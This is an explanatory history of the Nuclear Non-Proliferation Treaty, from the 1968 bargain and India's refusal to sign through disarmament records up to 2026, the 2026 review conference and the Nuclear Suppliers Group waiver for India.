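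This contrast arises partly from the commitments themselves. Inspectors can help check a pledge not to build weapons by counting fuel rods, but a government cannot promise a disarmament agreement by a certain date when its rival must also consent. Still, smaller steps, such as ending nuclear tests or the production of material for bombs, would have been easier to set deadlines for and to check. Other countries proposed both, and the superpowers refused to tie the treaty to either.

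Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing party must explain those events to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states hold the permanent seats. Article X also requires a conference after twenty-five years, at which a majority of the parties decides whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods.

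### What the non-nuclear states won and lost

The August 1967 draft offered the non-nuclear states much less. It mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as an intention. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, a chapter of its yearbook for 1967, records that Mexico asked to move the promises on disarmament and peaceful uses into the body of the treaty, where they would bind the parties. The superpowers accepted a revised version, which became Article VI. Sweden then secured an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament in that article and a reference in the preamble to ending all nuclear tests.

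Sweden also won a provision allowing a majority of the treaty's parties to call a review conference every five years. West Germany, Romania and Spain had wanted the conferences to be automatic. Britain added that the reviews should cover the aims in the preamble as well as the articles, so that governments could raise the test ban at the conferences.

Both superpowers had wanted a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy and Japan suggested that a party should be free to leave if there was no progress on disarmament within five years. In February 1967 Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told the Italian ambassador that the Soviet Union would never agree to this and that Italy seemed to be rejecting the idea of non-proliferation altogether. The eventual compromise was the conference after twenty-five years, which gave the non-nuclear parties one occasion when their majority would decide something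 the nuclear powers cared about.

The treaty's promises on peaceful uses also grew. In May 1967 the text gave parties a right to take part in the exchange of information. By June 1968 it also covered equipment and materials and committed parties to "facilitate" the exchange. Article V added that non-nuclear parties could obtain peaceful nuclear explosions from the nuclear powers at a low price. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had proposed that the nuclear powers sell fissionable material to non-nuclear states below the market price and pay part of the proceeds into a fund for developing countries, but American officials thought this was too much to concede in return for the treaty.

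Requests for firmer disarmament duties mostly failed. Brazil wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate a disarmament treaty as soon as possible and give the money saved to developing countries. Spain proposed a duty to destroy weapons, and India wanted an end to the production of material for them. The co-chairmen refused to name any specific measure in Article VI.

The non-nuclear states fared much the same on security guarantees. They got a weak promise of help if they came under nuclear attack, and no promise that the nuclear powers would never use nuclear weapons against them. In 1966, a delegate whose own country already had a nuclear ally had told the UN General Assembly that the non-aligned states needed definite treaty obligations, not a general declaration of support.

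The superpowers could not agree on a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states because of their allies. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, proposed covering only non-nuclear states with no nuclear weapons on their territory, which excluded West Germany because American weapons were based there. The United States preferred to cover any non-nuclear party that was not taking part in an attack with a nuclear power's help. The Soviet Union rejected the American version because it made no distinction between countries that hosted nuclear weapons and those that did not. The three nuclear powers in the talks also offered a Security Council resolution and their own declarations on helping non-nuclear states against nuclear attack. The American agency conceded in its history that these "added nothing to existing obligations under the U.N. Charter".

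French diplomats called the concessions of 1968 "more apparent than real", in a memorandum that the Wilson Center quotes. That description seems fair for disarmament and security, but it is less fair for peaceful uses, where Germany and others obtained a legal right to nearly all the technology they wanted, and for the twenty-five-year term, which left open whether the treaty would continue indefinitely.

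### India's objections in its own files

India had helped to write resolution 2028, and its nuclear programme was advanced enough to make a bomb a realistic option. By the spring of 1968 it had decided not to sign, although the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada were urging it to reconsider. On 11 April Ambassador M. A. Husain sent the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, a top-secret note on how to handle the coming General Assembly debate. Husain (1968), in *NPT and Security Assurances*, began with the four reasons that India had given in public for calling the treaty discriminatory:

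1. It did not stop vertical proliferation.
2. It had no purposeful link with general and complete disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular.
3. It would hamper the peaceful use of nuclear energy by non-nuclear powers.
4. It imposed inspection and control only on non-nuclear powers.

Husain then told the prime minister that India's stance on vertical proliferation was "purely tactical". India read resolution 2028 as requiring an end to weapons production, but he conceded that most countries did not. He added that even Romania and Brazil, the treaty's most ardent opponents, had proposed no amendment on the subject. This made India look more isolated than it was. According to the United Nations yearbook, Romania had asked in 1967 for a separate article committing the nuclear powers to specific measures to stop making nuclear weapons, reduce their stocks and finally destroy them.

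Husain had more respect for the complaint about disarmament, and thought it "entirely justifiable" to press the nuclear powers for early steps. India's basic objection on peaceful uses was to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. Only Brazil agreed, and Husain admitted that India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable". Like India, Switzerland, West Germany, Spain, Romania and Burma had asked for inspection to cover the nuclear powers. But Husain thought pressing the point could only embarrass the Soviet Union, and advised India to mention it lightly.

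Husain criticised the security assurances separately. He objected that they covered only members of the treaty and expressed an intention without binding anyone. They went no further than the UN Charter, and a veto could paralyse the Security Council. The three nuclear powers did not pledge to refrain from using their own weapons, and each could decide for itself whether nuclear blackmail had taken place. Yet Husain advised against voting no, because India might one day need even these weak assurances against China. He also wanted the delegation to avoid offending France, which was outside the treaty and might therefore supply nuclear help.

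Nine days later P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, gave the reasons in a different order and with more conviction in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968). He began with the precedent that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was unequal and discriminatory. India had also opposed dividing the world by ideology, alliance or wealth, and the non-proliferation treaty would add another division. He then argued that the treaty brought no tangible step towards disarmament, did nothing about vertical proliferation, would hamper peaceful uses, and put only the non-nuclear powers under inspection. He mentioned China only after these objections, as a hostile neighbour that had nuclear weapons and would not join the treaty. He ended with the size of the American and Soviet stockpiles, and said that refusing to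 sign would be a protest against them.

Haksar told the delegation to lay "special emphasis" on vertical proliferation, which Husain had called a tactical argument, and to insist on the same safeguards for all. He told it not to overplay or underplay the Chinese threat, and not to mention Pakistan. If others proposed stronger wording on disarmament, India was to vote for it and then explain that it did not go far enough. Haksar thought it "safe to predict" that no proposal would go far enough.

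### Principle, China and the option of a bomb

Weiss argues that India developed weapons while denouncing the rules against them as discriminatory. Homi Bhabha, who built up the Indian programme, warned as early as 1956 of a world divided into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". He also told a younger colleague, Raja Ramanna, that India should prove its capability before talking of non-violence and a world without nuclear weapons. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Bhabha persuaded Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri to accept work on a "peaceful nuclear explosive", which Article II would have stopped. India exploded such a device in 1974, and Ramanna admitted in 1997 that the test was "not all that peaceful".

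Gandhi also cited security, telling parliament that India had refused out of "enlightened self-interest and the considerations of national security". In April 1967 one of her senior officials, L. K. Jha, had taken Soviet and Indian drafts of a security guarantee to Washington. Rusk put off a decision. He feared that a guarantee could draw the United States into a war with the Soviet Union if Moscow backed China against India, and he did not want to take that risk to get India's signature. A guarantee might not have persuaded India to sign, since American officials were hearing at the same time that India no longer linked the two. But the search for one shows that unequal treatment was not India's only concern.

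Still, the complaint was more than an excuse. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, had proposed an end to nuclear tests in 1954, ten years before China had a bomb. Canada, which had American protection, shared the objection to one-sided inspection. Haksar repeated the case against discrimination in a secret paper for his own prime minister, where he also wrote that it was "neither necessary nor desirable" for India to possess nuclear weapons. But he was preparing a public position, so the paper's secrecy is weaker evidence of sincerity than it might be. Both officials also treated the refusal as settled, so their notes are better evidence of how they meant to defend it than of why the government refused.

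The cut-off date makes the motives especially hard to separate. Article IX counted China as a nuclear-weapon state and left India out, five years after China had defeated India in a border war. Weiss thinks this probably settled India's position permanently. The inequality itself threatened India, because the treaty recognised its enemy's bomb and would have forbidden its own. More equal terms would not have removed that threat unless China had accepted them, and China was not taking part in the talks. India described the treaty's unequal terms accurately, much as the Soviet Union had described the Baruch Plan's. Fairer drafting would have made India's refusal harder to defend, but alone it would probably not have secured India's signature.

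### Who stayed out and who joined

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. According to the full list printed by the IAEA, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and India, France, Brazil, Argentina and thirteen African states were among those abstaining. A vote in favour did not commit a state to join, and Israel, Pakistan and South Africa voted yes but stayed outside the treaty. Sixty-two countries signed when the treaty opened for signature on 1 July. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other signatories had ratified it.

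France and China did not join until 1992, although both could have entered at any time as nuclear-weapon states with few duties. The French delegate, Armand Bérard, told the Assembly that "the real issue was effective nuclear disarmament", which the treaty did not provide, but he promised that France would behave exactly as the parties did. The government in Beijing denounced the treaty as American and Soviet collusion against China. It had no vote in the Assembly, where the government on Taiwan still held China's seat and voted in favour. Both countries had built their bombs partly to be independent of the superpowers, so a treaty the superpowers had written in private was unlikely to appeal to them.

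Ganguly (2018) describes American policymakers' work to persuade the non-nuclear states as a "Herculean effort". West Germany had raised some of the most persistent objections, and in return it got assurances about NATO, a role for Euratom in inspections, and promises of nuclear fuel. Weiss adds that German negotiators wanted to keep a programme just short of a weapon, which Article IV allowed. Above all, West Germany and Japan had American protection, and Asterisk describes such protection as a trade in which allies gave up nuclear ambitions. West Germany signed in 1969 but ratified only in 1975, and Japan signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1976.

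These allies had made several of India's complaints. They wanted firmer steps towards disarmament, and West Germany also wanted inspection of the nuclear powers. They joined anyway, which suggests that states with another source of security found the terms easier to accept. Sweden fits this pattern less well, because it had considered building a bomb, had no formal nuclear guarantee, and lay close to the Soviet Union. But it had obtained several of its amendments, and its delegate in Geneva welcomed the complete draft of January 1968 with "relief and satisfaction". Its government probably also judged that Sweden would be safer without a bomb if its neighbours, including West Germany, also had none.

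## What became of the disarmament promise, 1970 to 2026

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, the world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads. The total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to 12,187 by the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count by the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

Five states had tested nuclear weapons by 1970. Israel has never confirmed having any, but HumanProgress' *Nuclear arsenals dwindle* dates its first to 1967. India, Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. South Africa built six bombs in secret, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up.

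India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. No other state has joined the treaty as a non-nuclear party and gone on to build a bomb, so the non-nuclear parties have mostly kept their side of the bargain.

The table below shows military stockpiles, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantling. The 2013 figures come from Kristensen and Norris (2013), *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, and the 2026 figures come from Kristensen and colleagues. Most are outside estimates, because few governments publish their own figures.

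| State | 1970 | 2013 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26,000 | 4,650 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 11,600 | 4,480 | 4,400 |
| China | 75 | 250 | 620 |
| France | 36 | 300 | 290 |
| Britain | 390 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 0 | 90–110 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 100–120 | 170 |
| Israel | Perhaps a few | 80 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | None known to be usable | 60 |

### Why the two sides read the numbers differently

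The nuclear powers point out that the number of warheads has fallen by more than 80 per cent since 1986, which is a real achievement. By Kristensen and Norris's count, the United States alone dismantled more than 13,000 warheads between 1990 and 2013. The nuclear powers also argue that Article VI requires them to negotiate in good faith, and that they can't disarm while their rivals refuse to.

States without nuclear weapons answer that measuring from 1986 exaggerates the progress, since arsenals had nearly doubled in the treaty's first sixteen years. Since 1970, they have fallen by about two thirds. These states can also cite the International Court of Justice, which advised unanimously in 1996 that states must both pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. The opinion is not binding, and the court set no deadline.

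The timing of the cuts also weakens the possessors' case. Kristensen and colleagues find that the overwhelming share of the reduction came in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended, although officials often credit arms control agreements. Those agreements mostly limited missiles, bombers and the warheads deployed on them. As of 2013, according to Kristensen and Norris, they had not required anyone to destroy warheads and had not covered short-range weapons or warheads in storage. So governments made many of the cuts voluntarily and can reverse them. Britain had planned to come down to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* records that in March 2026 France announced an increase of undisclosed size.

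The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. It fell by 144 during 2025, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, an annual survey covered in L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). Over the same year, the number of warheads available for use rose by roughly 130, to 9,745 (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). Part of that rise comes from a revised estimate of Russia's arsenal, so it overstates how many warheads the world built that year. The growth of China's arsenal is better established, and Kristensen and Korda expect it to continue.

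All nine nuclear-armed states are also modernising their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda judge that the programmes go well beyond maintenance, though they accept that ageing weapons are one motive. That motive is reasonable, because a government that means to keep some weapons until a treaty abolishes them all has to keep them safe and working. Most of the nine deployed new nuclear-capable systems in 2025. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and because the new missile is delayed, the old one will stay in service until at least 2050. A state without nuclear weapons that was promised disarmament in 1968 may reasonably doubt that promise when the plans run past 2050.

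Outsiders are also finding it harder to check whether the nuclear powers are disarming. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In remarks carried by allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), UN General Assembly president Khalilur Rahman noted that this left those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. Only the two governments could inspect under New START, but its required declarations gave everyone else some official figures. Britain stopped publishing its operational numbers in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would stop too. Meanwhile, the non-nuclear parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must still account to inspectors for their nuclear material down to the kilogram.

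### The permanent extension of 1995

In 1995 the parties met to decide on extending the treaty, as Article X required after twenty-five years. This was the non-nuclear parties' best chance to attach conditions. The five possessors and their allies wanted a permanent extension. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred renewable twenty-five-year terms, so that the possessors would have to show progress toward disarmament before each renewal.

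By the last week of the 1995 conference in New York, more than a hundred states had sponsored a Canadian proposal to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently, enough to win a vote. But extending it over the opposition of dozens of parties would have weakened the treaty. The chairman, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted a decision without a vote, which gave the doubters bargaining power. South Africa, newly democratic and a former nuclear-armed state, proposed that the extension come with a set of principles against which the parties could measure progress. On 11 May the conference adopted the extension and the principles without a vote.

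The non-nuclear states gave up the power to let the treaty lapse or to renew it on conditions. That power was weaker than it seems, because ending the treaty would also have freed their neighbours to build bombs, and most of them wanted to keep the treaty whatever the nuclear states did. Still, that power was the only leverage the treaty gave them over the nuclear states.

In return they received three things. The first was a stronger review process, with preparatory meetings in most of the years between conferences. The second was a list of principles and objectives, which called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests by the end of 1996, early agreement on a treaty to stop making material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the five to reduce their arsenals. The third was a resolution sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, which called on every state in the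 Middle East to join the treaty and work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Egypt and other Arab states had insisted on this resolution because they were being asked to renounce the bomb permanently while Israel stayed outside the treaty.

Only the first promise, which was procedural, was fully kept. Of the others, the test ban came closest. China tested a weapon four days after the conference's decision and France began a series of six tests that September, but negotiators finished the treaty in 1996, as promised. It has never entered into force, because all 44 states it names must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Still, all five possessors had stopped their announced test explosions by August 1996, so the non-nuclear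 states got much of the practical benefit of a ban without the legal guarantee.

Talks on bomb material have made no progress. They are assigned to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block them, and Pakistan has done so for years because it fears being left with a smaller stock than India.

The Middle East resolution had an early success when the United Arab Emirates, Djibouti and Oman joined the treaty within two years. Israel was then the only state in the region outside the treaty, and still is. The sponsors could not make Israel join, but they had backed the resolution in exchange for a permanent treaty, and Arab governments have raised the resolution at every review conference since.

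### Two more lists of promises

Later conferences made the promises more specific. In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals. Some of the steps were concrete enough to check. The United States and Russia were to bring START II, a treaty on long-range weapons, into force and preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Within about two years, the United States left the missile defence treaty and Russia abandoned START II in response. The parties also missed the five-year target they had set for a treaty on bomb material.

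The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. New START, which the United States and Russia had signed a few weeks earlier, entered into force in 2011 and cut each country's deployed long-range warheads to 1,550 under the treaty's counting rules. The five promised to report on their progress and did so in 2014, but gave little new information on numbers. The most precise commitment was to hold a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012. The organisers postponed it that November, and it never took place.

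Both lists failed mainly on commitments that needed the consent of a legislature, a rival or a state outside the treaty. The governments that signed could not meet those commitments alone, and neither list provided a remedy when they went unmet. This only partly excuses the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States chose to leave the missile defence treaty, and any of the five could have given exact figures in its reports without waiting for the others.

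### A ban for everyone

The 2010 conference also expressed "deep concern" about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons, and some governments used that phrase as the basis for a campaign. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, food supplies and emergency services. Most of the world's states took part. All five recognised possessors stayed away from the first two conferences, but the United States and Britain attended the third. Campaigners concluded that the non-nuclear states should stop waiting and ban the weapons themselves, as governments had banned landmines without the largest military powers.

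On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had taken part in the talks. The treaty entered into force in January 2021. It had 75 parties and 26 further signatories by the end of November 2026, according to allAfrica, but no nuclear-armed state has signed or joined it.

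The prohibition treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another state station them on their territory. They must also help people harmed by nuclear use or testing. The same ban covers every party. A nuclear-armed state can disarm before joining, or join and then destroy its weapons under a plan with deadlines. The parties decided in 2022 that the destruction should take no more than ten years. On paper, the treaty supplies much of what critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had found missing, including equal duties, a timetable and a way for nuclear-armed states to change their status.

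The treaty's supporters argue that deterrence cannot work for ever. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African ambassador who presided over the treaty's first review conference, told delegates that the idea of keeping nuclear weapons for ever without using them "defies credibility". Small risks add up over time. If, for illustration, the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war over a century would be about 63 per cent. IPPNW (2026), a doctors' organisation, made a medical case to the conference, starting from what medicine should do "when there is no cure". Supporters also hope that a legal ban will make the weapons shameful to own, even for states that refuse to sign.

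Critics reply that the risk of deterrence must be weighed against the risk of doing without it. On the day of the 2017 vote, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend ever to join the treaty. They credited deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than seventy years, and objected that the treaty would not eliminate a single weapon. Other critics fault its inspection rules, which leave the details of verifying disarmament for later and do not require non-nuclear parties to accept the IAEA's stricter Additional Protocol. Some also worry that the treaty puts pressure only on democracies, where campaigners can organise.

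Sweden's choice shows how strongly the security argument can influence even a sympathetic government. Sweden was among the most persistent advocates of disarmament in the 1960s, and it voted for the prohibition treaty in 2017. Two years later, the government decided not to sign after an official inquiry advised against it. Sweden joined NATO in 2024 and now relies on American nuclear weapons for part of its protection.

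The critics have been right about warheads so far, as the number available for use has risen since the prohibition treaty took effect. But it is early to expect a different result, and the supporters' hope of changing attitudes is harder to test. The landmine ban, their favourite precedent, has become less encouraging. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it because they feared Russia. The prohibition treaty shows at least that equal terms can attract many states without nuclear weapons and still not persuade any nuclear-armed state to join.

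The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ran from 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration's rejection of "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts". The declaration also calls on all other states to join the treaty and, as the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki notes in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026), warns against talk that makes the spread of nuclear weapons seem normal. The main practical result was an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. The parties put off creating a trust fund, so it is not yet clear who will pay for that help over the longer term.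 Benefits under the IAEA's technical cooperation programme have a similar weakness, although here the states that possess nuclear weapons are not even parties to the treaty.

### The 2026 review conference

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on a final document, as also happened in 2015 and 2022. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the immediate cause largely to one paragraph that said Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", in a draft of eight pages.

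The United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, according to diplomats who spoke anonymously. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The two delegations had been quarrelling since the first day, when the United States opposed Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the draft forward for adoption. He mentioned difficulties with more than one section but called the Iran paragraph "a very important reason".

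Both sides had a serious case. The IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States and many other states wanted the document to express concern about this. Iran answered that two nuclear-armed states had attacked the inspected facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. One of them, Israel, has never accepted the treaty's obligations. The attacks are a worrying precedent for any state without nuclear weapons that is deciding how much to show inspectors, whatever it thinks of Iran. The dispute has since moved to the Security Council. Arete News reports that the IAEA has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, while the Iranian government maintains that the war made inspections impossible.

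Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue also deadlocked each of the two previous conferences, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, a dispute that had little to do with the bargain of 1968. In 2015, however, the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, which the parties had promised in 1995 and again in 2010. Arab governments had accepted a permanent treaty partly in return for that promise, so leaving regional issues aside would mean asking them to stop raising a promise that has not been kept.

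The older quarrel would have continued in 2026 even without the paragraph on Iran. Non-nuclear states want dates, figures and regular reports on disarmament, while the five nuclear-weapon states prefer to tie further cuts to an improvement in world security. On peaceful uses, developing countries want reliable funding and fewer conditions on trade, and suppliers want stricter inspection first. Iran is part of this dispute too, because it has long claimed a right to enrich uranium under Article IV and American governments have denied that any such right exists. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026) still found the parties divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses (*The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 review*).

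Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) warns that the review process is becoming irrelevant. The treaty remains in force, and delegates at the conference repeatedly expressed support for it. Even when the conferences of 2000 and 2010 agreed on documents, the possessors left many of their commitments unmet. But since 1995 these conferences have been the non-nuclear parties' main opportunity to question the five together about disarmament. The parties have not agreed on a document since 2010, so they still measure the possessors against promises that are at least sixteen years old.

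## Nuclear and missile supplier groups and the exception made for India

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows exporters to sell nuclear goods to non-nuclear states only under safeguards, but it does not list the goods or cover designs and know-how. The exporters filled these gaps through informal groups that most of their customers could not join. The main one, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began as a response to India's first nuclear test. In 2008 it exempted India from its central rule, although India had refused the treaty in 1968 and still had nuclear weapons.

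### The 1974 test

In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS, under a Commonwealth aid plan. The United States supplied heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for a reactor to run on natural uranium. By 1964 India also had a plant at Trombay, near Mumbai, that could extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. According to Weiss, the contracts for the reactor and the heavy water specified "peaceful use", but no inspectors checked how India used either.

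In 1970 American officials warned India in writing that they would not accept an explosive made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor as a peaceful use. India held that a "peaceful nuclear explosion" met the terms of its supply contracts, and on 18 May 1974 it set off a device of about 12 kilotons under the Rajasthan desert. Sarkar (2012) points out in *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the test broke no treaty India had signed. The 1963 test ban allowed underground explosions, and India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The only promises it could have broken were in the supply contracts, which Canada and the United States had to interpret and enforce themselves.

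### Seven exporters meet in London

Some exporters had been meeting in Vienna since 1971, chaired by Claude Zangger, to agree on which equipment the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards rule covered. Their list left out technology. France, a major exporter that had refused to join the treaty, took no part, so a supplier that insisted on strict terms could lose the sale to a French firm.

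American records in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describe how the new group took shape. Advisers offered Kissinger, then secretary of state, a choice between a large public conference and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states. He chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage. French officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and Kissinger reassured them that the group would decide only by consensus, which protected reluctant sellers but not buyers.

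Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany met in London in 1975 and agreed on guidelines that autumn. Buyers could not read the guidelines until 1978, when the IAEA published them. Canada had wanted a stricter rule allowing exports only to states with comprehensive safeguards. France opposed it, and the group stopped meeting in 1978, partly because of this dispute. It did not meet again until 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, and it adopted the stricter rule in 1992.

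### How the group controls a sale

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments and no formal secretariat. Its guidelines are not legally binding, so each government applies them through its own export laws. The group keeps two lists, according to its own account in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. The trigger list covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and selling one triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buying country. The dual-use list, which members added in 1992, covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses.

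A firm that wants to sell a reactor abroad applies to its own government for a licence. Officials check the lists and require the buyer's government to promise formally not to use the item in an explosive, to keep it secure and under safeguards, and to demand the same terms if it resells it. The officials then decide alone, because the group does not rule on individual licences. If a government refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the other members, who agree not to approve the same sale without consulting it. This makes it harder for the buyer to find another seller. Since 2004 the guidelines have also included controls on unlisted goods that may be meant for a weapons programme.

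A country can join the Nuclear Suppliers Group only if every existing member agrees, and it should be able to supply goods on the group's control lists. A country that only buys these goods therefore has little prospect of joining, and about three quarters of the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty are not members. Most members also import nuclear goods and give the same assurances as outsiders when they do, but a member can block a new rule it dislikes. An outsider can only declare that it will follow the guidelines, which gives it "no rights or privileges".

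The Missile Technology Control Regime places similar limits on sales of rockets and drones. The G7 countries set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, describes it, like the nuclear group, as an arrangement among like-minded countries with no treaty behind it. Members will rarely sell a complete system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and they license lesser items case by case. Buyers have a grievance here too, since a rocket that launches satellites uses much the same technology as a ballistic missile. But unlike nuclear buyers, they could not say that the sellers had narrowed a legal right, because no treaty had promised them rockets.

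### A right with new conditions

Article IV promised treaty parties a share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the suppliers have since added conditions of their own. Their first guidelines called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to treaty parties under inspection. In 1994 they agreed that an exporter should authorise a sale only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of weapons, whatever treaties the buyer had joined.

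In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group limited enrichment and reprocessing sales to states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had accepted the IAEA's voluntary Additional Protocol. Argentina and Brazil had not accepted the protocol, but as members of the group they secured an alternative for states with a regional inspection system like theirs. Countries outside the group could not bargain over the rules.

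The Non-Aligned Movement, which consists mostly of developing countries, repeated the complaint at the 2026 review conference. Its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) objected to "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" and claimed a sovereign right to the full fuel cycle. In another statement the same day, the movement argued that any limit on nuclear sales to a party with comprehensive safeguards was "inconsistent with the letter and spirit of the Treaty".

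The suppliers reply that the right was never unconditional. Article IV requires parties to use nuclear energy in line with their pledges not to spread or acquire weapons, so an exporter that doubts a buyer's compliance may refuse the sale. The group maintains, in an account reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that exporters have refused listed goods to few treaty parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. This is hard to check because the group's meetings are confidential, and a count of refusals leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, added on the group's behalf that common rules give governments and industry the confidence to trade.

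An informal group can also act quickly. The suppliers agreed on the dual-use list within about a year of learning what Iraq had bought, without amending the treaty. But the group had previously gone thirteen years without meeting, so its speed depends on the sellers agreeing.

The 1992 rule had more support among buyers than the complaint suggests. A committee of the 1990 review conference had recommended it, and the treaty's parties endorsed it in the principles they adopted in 1995. Non-nuclear parties had good reason to want it, because they had opened all their nuclear activities to inspectors, while countries outside the treaty could buy a reactor and accept inspections of that reactor alone. The rule removed that advantage, but the suppliers later restored it for India.

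### The waiver of 2008

India could not meet the 1992 rule without opening its weapons plants to inspectors. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Manmohan Singh, the Indian prime minister, agreed to restore civilian nuclear trade anyway. Bush's administration wanted India as a partner in balancing China's power, and American companies hoped for contracts. The United States could change its own law, but it could change the group's rules only if all 45 countries then in the group agreed.

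*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) records India's offer to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards and accept an Additional Protocol for them. India also offered not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, to follow the group's guidelines on its own exports, to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and to work towards a treaty to end the production of bomb material. In return, the group's members could sell India reactors, fuel and other listed goods for its inspected civilian facilities.

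| | Non-nuclear party to the treaty | India after the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Renounces them by treaty | Keeps them and can build more |
| Inspection | Covers all nuclear material | Covers facilities that India declares civilian |
| Nuclear tests | Article II rules them out | Voluntary moratorium |
| Imported reactors and fuel | Available under safeguards | Available for inspected civilian facilities |
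| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Suppliers show restraint | Suppliers show restraint, and the 2011 rule excludes states outside the treaty |

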